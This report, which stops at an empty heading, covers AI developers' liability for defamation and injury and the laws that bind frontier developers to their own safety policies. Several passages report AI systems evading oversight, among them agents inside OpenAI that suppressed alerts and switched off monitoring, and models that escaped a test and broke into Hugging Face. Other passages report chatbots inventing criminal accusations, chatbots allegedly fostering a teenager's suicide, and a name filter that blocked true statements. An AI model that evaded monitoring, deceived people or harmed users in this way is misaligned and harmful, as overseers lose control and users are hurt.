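The story must therefore have been worth more than £50,000 to Morgan. A press council would have stopped him only if its ruling had cost the newspaper more than the story's value minus £50,000. The example is a single anecdote from Morgan's own memoirs, which Finkelstein and Tiffen quote.

The penalty needed to deter a breach rises sharply when the breach is hard to detect. If the gain is £50,000 and the chance of being caught is 5%, the total cost of being caught has to exceed £1 million (£50,000 ÷ 0.05). This may explain why the law did so little to prevent phone hacking, although hacking was a crime. A journalist and a private detective went to prison for it in January 2007, but most victims had no idea that anyone had listened to their messages. The News of the World closed in 2011, an enormous loss that its staff had probably never expected to face.

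Legal costs also matter less to editors if few victims sue. If only one in ten can afford a lawyer, an editor who expects to pay £50,000 in damages when sued should count only £5,000. A free complaints system can reach the other nine, which is one of the best arguments for having a council as well as the courts. *Maintaining Freedom with Responsibility* calls the two services complementary. People who want compensation or a binding injunction go to court, while the PCC charged nothing and took 36 days on average to reach a ruling. The paper also argues that editors settle complaints early because they fear an adverse ruling. That would make R and C larger than Morgan's example suggests, though the paper is sympathetic to the councils it describes.

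Who pays also matters. Morgan's employer would have paid the £50,000, while Morgan got the credit for the front page. The Swedish system is better designed in this respect because the editor who approves a story must defend it in court. This fits the MediaAcT researchers' suggestion that journalists take rules more seriously when their own careers are at risk.

Many breaches are unintended. The Telegraph said that "one in 12" was a human error, and no penalty can deter a mistake that nobody knows they are making. But penalties can make it worthwhile to employ someone to check the figures. Irish defamation law treats unintended errors less harshly, allowing courts to award punitive damages only if the publisher knew that the statement was untrue or did not care whether it was.

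Raising legal costs has a serious drawback because they also fall on accurate journalism. A newspaper may drop a true story about a rich businessman if defending it would cost more than publishing it is worth. The 2026 Act contains measures against abusive lawsuits of this kind, including damages for their targets, but these were not yet in force in the Law Reform Commission's text. A press council does much less harm when it investigates a story that turns out to be accurate, because the newspaper only has to answer letters.

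### Do codes need liability?

American newsrooms have written codes for decades despite having much less to fear from defamation law. In 1964, the Supreme Court held in New York Times v. Sullivan that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later cases extended this rule to other public figures. Private individuals generally have to prove at least negligence. American editors therefore had other reasons to write codes, such as protecting their newspapers' reputations and telling staff what to do.

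Liability can even discourage codes. American media lawyers have long worried that a claimant could show the jury a newspaper's rules and ask why the reporter had ignored them. The danger is greatest when a private person sues, because a breach of the rules may help prove negligence. It is smaller when the claimant is a public figure, because the Supreme Court said in Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989) that even an extreme departure from professional standards was not enough to prove actual malice. The Society of Professional Journalists says in a note to its code that the code is not legally enforceable.

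A publisher that follows this advice may write a vaguer code or no code at all. Ireland's old section 26 reduced this problem by giving publishers credit for following the code, although a breach could still count against them.

The United States has codes but no national council, so it does not show whether a council could succeed without strong liability. American publishers had little to gain from the National News Council as a substitute for lawsuits, because they already won most of their protection in court. That may have contributed to the council's failure as much as the lack of a threat of statutory regulation did. The two causes are hard to separate because both come from the First Amendment.

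Canada is a better test of whether liability keeps publishers in a council. Its defamation law is much closer to England's, but publishers left its regional councils in large numbers. In July 2011, Sun Media withdrew its newspapers, including 27 of the province's 37 dailies, from the Ontario Press Council. The Manitoba Press Council closed in January 2012, after its last newspapers had left. Fielden concludes that newspapers leave when they have no stake in a voluntary system and suffer no consequences for leaving. Canadian publishers could still be sued for defamation after they left. Liability encourages newspapers to be careful, but it encourages them to join a council only if membership makes lawsuits rarer, cheaper or easier to win.

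Defamation law also covers only part of what the codes cover. The "one in 12" headline was unfair to illegal migrants in London, but it named none of them, and a group that large cannot normally sue. The Telegraph's story about school fees described a family that apparently did not exist, and so could not sue. Other laws, chiefly those on privacy, harassment and data protection, fill some of the gaps. But for many inaccuracies L is zero, and only the newspaper's concern for its reputation and the cost of a correction deter it.

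The law also largely leaves the treatment of bereaved people to the codes. Under the Editors' Code, reporters should approach them with sympathy and discretion. In English law, people cannot sue for defamation on behalf of a dead relative, and a single insensitive visit is unlikely to count as harassment, which normally requires a course of conduct. John Chapman's parents, who learned of the airstrike that killed him from a Sun reporter at their door, would probably have had no claim in court. They could complain to IPSO because the industry had adopted a rule that the law did not require.

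## Who is legally answerable for what an AI model says or causes?

People can sue a newspaper over a false story because its staff wrote and approved it and the company published it. When a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, nobody at the developer has read the sentence, and the next user who asks may get a different answer. Claimants have still sued AI companies over false statements and over deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. Their chances depend on the country and the kind of harm.

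### Why a model's output fits defamation law badly

Claimants in American defamation cases normally have to prove that the defendant published a false statement, was at fault and caused damage. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), an article by two practising lawyers, says these rules presume an identifiable human speaker.

Fault is the hardest part of a defamation claim over a model's output. In the United States, a public figure has to prove actual malice, which depends on the publisher's state of mind. A model has no state of mind that a court can examine, and the developer's staff never saw the sentence, so they had no beliefs about it. They do know that the model will make some false statements, and American courts have to decide whether this general knowledge is enough to establish actual malice.

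Users also shape what the model writes by choosing the question, sometimes a leading one, and they are often the only people to read the answer. If claimants asked the question themselves, nobody else has seen the statement. Even when other people have seen it, answers vary so much that it is hard to show how many read the same falsehood.

Developers also warn users that answers may be wrong. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and developers argue that no reasonable reader would rely on a chatbot after being told to check what it says.

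Claimants in England and Ireland normally have an easier task because they do not have to prove fault or falsity. The main question there is whether a developer counts as a publisher or a distributor. If it counts as a publisher, it would probably struggle to show the reasonable belief that the public-interest defence requires, because nobody held any belief about the statement.

### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

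American internet companies have a defence that newspapers don't have for their own articles. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook.

The immunity does not cover a company's own content. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so a developer is protected only if it was not even partly responsible for creating or developing the text its model produced.

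The best argument for protection is that a model draws on other people's writing and responds automatically to the user's prompt. American courts have often protected search engines that display extracts from other sites, and a summary that closely paraphrases a false web page is not very different. The argument is much weaker when the model makes something up, because there is no other author to sue.

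Most commentators think the immunity does not apply, at least to invented facts. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why it offers no protection for AI-generated content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote the section, have also said that it was not meant for generative AI. Bloomberg Government says more cautiously that the immunity "may not apply" if the AI is the company's own product.

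Developers have been slow to rely on this defence. Google did not use it when asking the court to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit, and Character Technologies did not use it at the same stage of a case about a teenager's death. They may have had tactical reasons, and a defendant can sometimes raise a defence later, but their choices suggest limited confidence in it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

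The first American case to reach a full decision was unusually weak. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT warned him that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information about the period in question. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation.

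Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was immediately suspicious of the accusation and established within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, which *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out with quotations from the order:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT invented things, would not have taken the summary as fact.
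- **Fault.** Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure he also had to prove actual malice, and OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company had worked hard to reduce such errors.
- **Damage.** Walters admitted that he had suffered none. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

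Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew made mistakes. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability rather than negligence. Newspapers also know they will print some errors, and courts do not find them negligent merely for publishing.

The ruling on meaning would not help a developer much if the reader believed the accusation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *Defamation in the AI Era*, calls the grounds narrow and expects harder cases involving users who do not know the risk or companies that ignore repeated warnings.

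The ruling on fault may matter more in the long run. Eric Goldman's blog points out that if courts judge a developer by the standards of its industry, OpenAI will nearly always meet them because it largely sets them, while smaller companies could find it harder. The same reasoning gives written standards some legal weight, since a claimant could use developers' promises as a starting point for showing what a careful developer does.

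### Wolf River Electric and Robby Starbuck

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence of damage, which Walters lacked. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had seen a claim through Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued the company. It filed a defamation claim against Google in March 2025.

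So far the two sides have mainly fought over which court should hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court, which large companies often prefer, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains. A letter served with the complaint put Wolf River's 2024 losses at $24.7 million, which was enough for Google to know at once that it could apply for the move, but Google missed the deadline. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Mealey's also reported in *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company will generally have to prove negligence rather than actual malice.

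Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two companies. He sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He dropped that case after a settlement under which he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026), so no court ruled on it.

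Starbuck's case against Google, filed in Delaware that October, concerns 22 statements from the previous ten weeks. They included false accusations of rape, a made-up conviction for assault and claims by a fictitious ex-wife. Google did not argue that any of them were true, but said Starbuck had not shown who read them, and had not shown actual malice or damage.

In July 2026, the judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). She had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. That standard is easier to meet than the one in federal courts, and much easier than the one Walters faced after both sides had gathered evidence. She declined to consider Google's disclaimers yet because she had no evidence of what they said or which users had seen them.

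Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the AI itself. He alleges that Google's AI produced output stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he was relying on the word of an AI he called a habitual liar. Adams said she could not assume at this stage that the AI never told the truth. But a chatbot that invents convictions can easily invent usage figures and motives too, so these statements will probably be weak evidence unless Google's own records support them.

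Starbuck's complaints to Google are better evidence. He complained publicly about earlier false statements in 2023, and Google's legal department received two letters from him in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the letters identified the same falsehoods, and the staff responsible could have stopped them but did nothing, he may be able to prove that particular people at Google knew about them. This would address the main difficulty in proving fault, because employees who ignored a specific complaint could not claim they never saw the statement.

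### The Munich judgment

German law offers claimants a route that does not depend on fault. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name.

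The overview had mixed up the publisher with unrelated businesses. One of its sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. Two companies in the publishing group complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the companies to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

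On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted an interim injunction against most of the claims. (Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, dates the ruling to 12 June, as did other news reports.) German courts can order someone who directly violates another's rights to stop, whether or not that person was at fault. Search engines normally count only as indirect participants, who have to act once they learn of an obvious violation. The court put Google in the first group, for these reasons:

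1. The overview answered the question in its own words and with its own structure, ending with advice on what to do.
2. It contained claims that none of the linked pages made.
3. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
4. Google could have compared the overview with the linked pages, without needing to contact anyone who ran them.
5. People can use the internet without AI summaries, so the special protection that German courts give search engines was not needed here.
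6. Otherwise the publishers would have had no adequate remedy, because they could not sue the linked websites for something the websites had never said.

Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument by applying a rule from press law. Some people read only the front page, so a newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects the impression it gives. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

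The court that held Google liable for incorrect AI answers accepted that Google can invoke freedom of expression in principle, but gave it less weight because the AI overview came from an algorithm and was mainly a commercial service. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had denied AI statements any protection as free speech.

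If Google disobeys, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and the court can order its managers detained. But the companies sought an injunction, not damages. Damages generally do require fault under German law. The court also said a milder rule might require Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but this made no difference here because Google had received one.

Google said it would appeal and stressed that the decision was not final. The case cannot reach Germany's Federal Court of Justice because it was an interim proceeding. A ruling from Hamm on unfair competition can reach that court, and Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects it to take up the question there. Vetrugno also cites courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg, and sees German courts converging on liability.

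Two German courts have described AI search summaries in ways that are hard to reconcile. On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over the summaries. It held that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites and that Google merely supplies the technical framework. The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach in its analysis, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The two rulings can both stand because the claims were different.

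English courts have not yet decided who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's answer. Inforrm (2026) suggests that a claimant like Walters would probably lose in England too, because a falsehood that one person read and disbelieved is unlikely to cause serious harm. As people come to trust AI more, however, courts may be less willing to assume that readers doubt a chatbot's answers.

### When someone is hurt

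Publishers face much less legal risk when readers injure themselves than when a publication defames someone. In 1991, a federal appeals court in California rejected a claim by two people who had become seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. The court held that the guide's ideas were not a "product" and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A developer treated exactly like a publisher might therefore have little liability for its model's bad advice.

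Claimants in chatbot cases have tried to avoid that result by suing over the design of the software. Some claims are for negligence, which requires a breach of a duty of care. Others are for product liability, which requires a defective product and often applies even if the maker was careful.

The most important ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had close ties to it. She alleged that the app encouraged children to become dependent on it and lacked basic protections.

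In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the characters' words were speech protected by the First Amendment. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check ages, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

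This ruling is the clearest American statement that an AI company can owe its users a duty of care, but it was preliminary, because Conway decided only what would follow if the allegations were true. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury considered the evidence and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Raine v. OpenAI raises similar questions about a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide, although OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages. They also allege that the company rushed its safety tests to release the model before a rival's. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100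 times and that he had broken its terms of use. The case had not reached trial by early 2026.

Both teenagers used the products that their parents blame. A duty to people who never used the product is harder to establish, but it matters more for the dangers that safety policies address, because a cyberattack or a biological weapon can harm them too. In a December 2025 lawsuit that raises this problem on a smaller scale, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her.

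Companies that use chatbots to serve customers may themselves owe those customers a duty of care. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held that the airline owed the passenger a duty of care. The ruling did not address the liability of the company that developed the underlying technology.

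### The new European rules

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to bring fault-based claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, could have presumed that a breach of duty had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, which leaves such claims to each country's own law.

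The second law, the new Product Liability Directive, was adopted and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not fault. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

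The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes
- the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

The list does not include damage to reputation. The directive's introduction also excludes purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination as grounds for a claim by themselves. Only individuals can claim compensation, so the Munich publishers would have failed both because of the type of damage and because they are not individuals.

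Bad advice will be harder to classify. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps the principle that information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether dangerous advice from a chatbot is faulty software or wrong information.

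### Should AI companies be liable like publishers?

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that AI companies should be treated as publishers. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, they argue, so it should also be liable when AI writes the summaries. Otherwise, companies would have an incentive to replace people with AI to avoid liability. Schneier and Sanders accept that this would make some AI services unprofitable.

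They estimate that Google's AI summaries contain 16,000 errors a second, by applying a 10% error rate to 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure must be lower, and they acknowledge that most errors are harmless. Even a small fraction would be far more errors than any newspaper prints. This volume strengthens their argument about the scale of possible harm, but it also shows why no developer could check each answer as an editor checks a story.

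Opponents fear that developers would respond by answering less. Grünecker warns of "overly restrictive content moderation". In a small example from late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. The block prevented true statements about him as well as false ones, and a rich person with something to hide might want the same treatment.

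Holding the developer liable can also misplace blame. A user who coaxes a model into a defamatory answer and then publishes it seems more responsible than the developer, as does a website that published a falsehood the model summarised correctly. The Munich court's reasoning is most persuasive for claims that appear in no source, because the system itself introduced the error.

A rule that made developers liable once they had received a specific complaint would meet several of these objections. It would not require them to check every answer in advance, and it would give people like the Munich publishers a remedy. Bloomberg Government expects American courts to treat a failure to act after notice as evidence of recklessness. The rule would work only if complaints reached someone able to deal with them, and it would not help people who never learn what a chatbot tells others about them. A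 newspaper can print a correction, but a developer cannot easily correct the record with users who have already read the answer.

### How far is it true that developers have no editorial liability?

At least one German court, in Munich, has held a company directly responsible for its AI's statements, using rules developed for the press. That ruling is not final, and a Berlin court has taken a different view. The question is open in England and Ireland, where developers could be more exposed than in America because there is no fault requirement. An answer may come sooner from Canada, where the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over an AI summary that wrongly identified him as a sex offender. Schneier and Sanders described the case as ongoing in June 2026.

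In the United States, the statement is closer to the truth in practice than in law. No statute clearly exempts developers, and Starbuck's case shows that a judge may let a claim go ahead. But the one full decision favoured OpenAI, and plaintiffs must prove fault, which protects developers even if Section 230 does not.

Developers can still have a duty of care. American courts may hold them to a stricter standard than publishers for injuries, and from 9 December European product law will too, at least for defects in the software. Injury claims give developers a reason to be careful, but a person who discovers that a developer skipped a promised safety test cannot bring one if the omission has not yet harmed anyone.

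## What happens when an AI developer is accused of breaking its own safety policy?

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety policy may also be breaking California law, even if nobody gets hurt. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the biggest developers to write, publish and follow a safety policy. This is a form of co-regulation, because each company chooses its own rules and the statute makes them binding.

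### What SB 53 requires

Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Their policies must deal with catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable danger that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

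- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The Act lists ten topics that a policy must cover, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. It does not set any thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

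Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Large developers must include a summary of the risk assessments they carried out under their policy and the results. A system card can serve as this report. A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its policy, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

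Only the attorney general can sue for a violation. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company with these duties. A developer could easily gain more than $1 million by skipping a slow test and releasing a model a week early, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent unless a court finds many violations.

Everyone else can only ask the attorney general to intervene, and the Act gives them no right to a decision or an explanation. Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a skipped test or a missing report does not count as one. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The office must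 review incidents that developers report but can choose whether to review those that the public reports.

The critical safety incident reports that AI developers file with California are exempt from the state's public records law. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Because of the exemption, outsiders cannot look up whether OpenAI also reported this to the state as a critical safety incident. The state will publish anonymised information about incidents every year, starting in January 2027.

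A developer can change its policy whenever it likes. It must review the policy at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the Act does not prohibit a weaker policy. The company can apparently work under its new rules for several weeks before the public sees them. A newspaper that belongs to IPSO cannot change its code on its own, because a committee writes one code for all members.

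*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report written by a large group for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this light approach. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets the companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and gives the government some ways to check their claims. The report calls the law a first step and recommends that California get better at evaluating models. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI.

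OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety policies and follow them. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies, with staff assigned to read their policies.

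In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill that requires developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they are complying with their own policies. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, and by November Ziosi counted Illinois alongside New York as a state with a framework inspired by SB 53. An auditor can see test records that the public won't. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the same arrangement made people doubt the Press Complaints Commission. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety policies and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

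The European Union relies less on what each company promises. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. Companies that sign the code promise to write a safety framework, follow it and send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

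Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A business that builds its product on someone else's model has the right to send the AI Office a reasoned complaint about that model's developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model. Ordinary users have no equivalent right to complain to the office about a general-purpose model.

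The public cannot always read the document that a developer must follow in Europe. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is its complete policy for California but only a public summary of its policy for the EU.

### Broken promises as deception

Long before SB 53, American consumer law prohibited companies from deceiving the public about their own conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it since the late 1990s to enforce website privacy policies, which were also voluntary and written by the companies themselves. A company did not have to promise much, but if it broke a promise that mattered to consumers, the FTC could accuse it of deception. The FTC normally gets an order against the company first and can seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches of a 2012 order.

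A safety policy could be enforceable in the same way, though it is harder to show that it influenced consumers, because few people read a developer's policy on biological weapons before choosing a chatbot. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports emerged at the end of September 2026 that the FTC was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

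States have similar laws. In June 2026, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, in a case mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. The department also wants the court to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. That would make one named person answerable, slightly like Sweden's responsible editor, though Altman never agreed to answer for the company in this way.

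| Law | Who can bring a case | What the developer must have done | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Broken its policy or another duty in the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Acted unlawfully, unfairly or deceptively | Court orders and repayment; in cases brought by officials, also up to $2,500 per violation |
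| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC | Misled consumers about something that mattered to them | Usually an order, with penalties for disobeying it |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Broken a duty in the Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. None of the duties these laws place on developers of frontier models applied yet, but in 2023 Google had promised the US government that it would publish reports on significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers had also promised to be open about how they assessed severe risks.

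Google said the March release was experimental, although people with free accounts could use the model within days. It published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller technical report later that month. Critics said the model card contained too little about safety testing for anyone to judge the model.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google denied breaking any commitment. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and Google did not have to change anything.

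Both sides agreed on the dates and disputed only whether an experimental release counted as a release. A press council could have answered that question in a few weeks from public documents. SB 53 now partly answers it by requiring a developer to publish its report when it makes a new model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still call a public release an evaluation, but it would find it hard to persuade a court that this was the main purpose if millions of people were using the model for free.

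### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 about six weeks after the law took effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported Midas's argument that a High rating called for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its real abilities. Midas said OpenAI did not seem to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

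OpenAI replied that Midas had misinterpreted the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report released with the model, saying that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

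OpenAI may always have meant the rule this way, but it wrote the rule, announced its interpretation on the day it needed it, and decided that its own model was exempt. When the Telegraph and Jonathan Portes disagreed about the meaning of "illegal migrant", an outside committee decided how the code applied. In contract law, courts often resolve an ambiguity against whoever drafted the document. SB 53 does not direct judges to do the same with safety policies, and no judge has had to consider the question, because the attorney general does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint.

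### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, Midas accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the main allegation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework divides risks into four categories and uses tiers 1 to 3 to describe how dangerous a model is. OpenAI later released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of their system cards mentioned the tiers.

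OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying with SB 53. It said its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach. Tyler Johnston, Midas's founder, pointed out that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow them.

Whether OpenAI broke its policy depends on what the policy promised, and this varies between the four categories:

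- **Cyber offence.** OpenAI did publish a rating for Astra, but on its other scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model Critical, in words that closely resemble the description of tier 3. A reader could work out the tier, so the omission matters less here.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The older framework also rates biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI says in the newer one that it has mainly built safeguards against these two dangers, and that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information.
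- **Harmful manipulation.** The policy sets out no tiers for this category, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". Midas therefore has little to complain about.
- **Loss of control.** The policy has three tiers, which depend on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive the people monitoring it. According to Midas, the older framework contains no assessment of this risk, so there is no other rating for readers to use.

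Loss of control is therefore the most serious gap. It is also the risk made most obvious by the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. The Astra system card, on OpenAI's safety site, covers some related behaviour. It reports that in realistic tests Astra was much less likely than an earlier model to take destructive actions or get round controls, and that researchers need ways to check a model's intentions beyond reading its written reasoning. But the public cannot tell from results like these which tier OpenAI thought the model had reached.

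OpenAI's best defence is the policy's qualified wording. The company promises to use tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It promises to publish "details" of its assessments when it launches a model, but does not say that these will include a tier.

Other passages in the policy help Midas, because they state without qualification that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and likelihood of loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If OpenAI did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the results. Otherwise, it has to explain why the assessment was not appropriate or practicable for its most capable model. Midas seems to have the better argument here, but a court could accept the tests in the system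 card as a sufficient summary.

The case also shows why making a policy legally enforceable can make it vaguer. American newspapers' lawyers worried that a plaintiff would use a detailed code against them, and a developer's lawyers have the same reason to add "where appropriate" to its promises. SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it penalises a company for breaking a clear promise but not for making a vague one, as long as its policy covers the required topics.

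### California sues OpenAI

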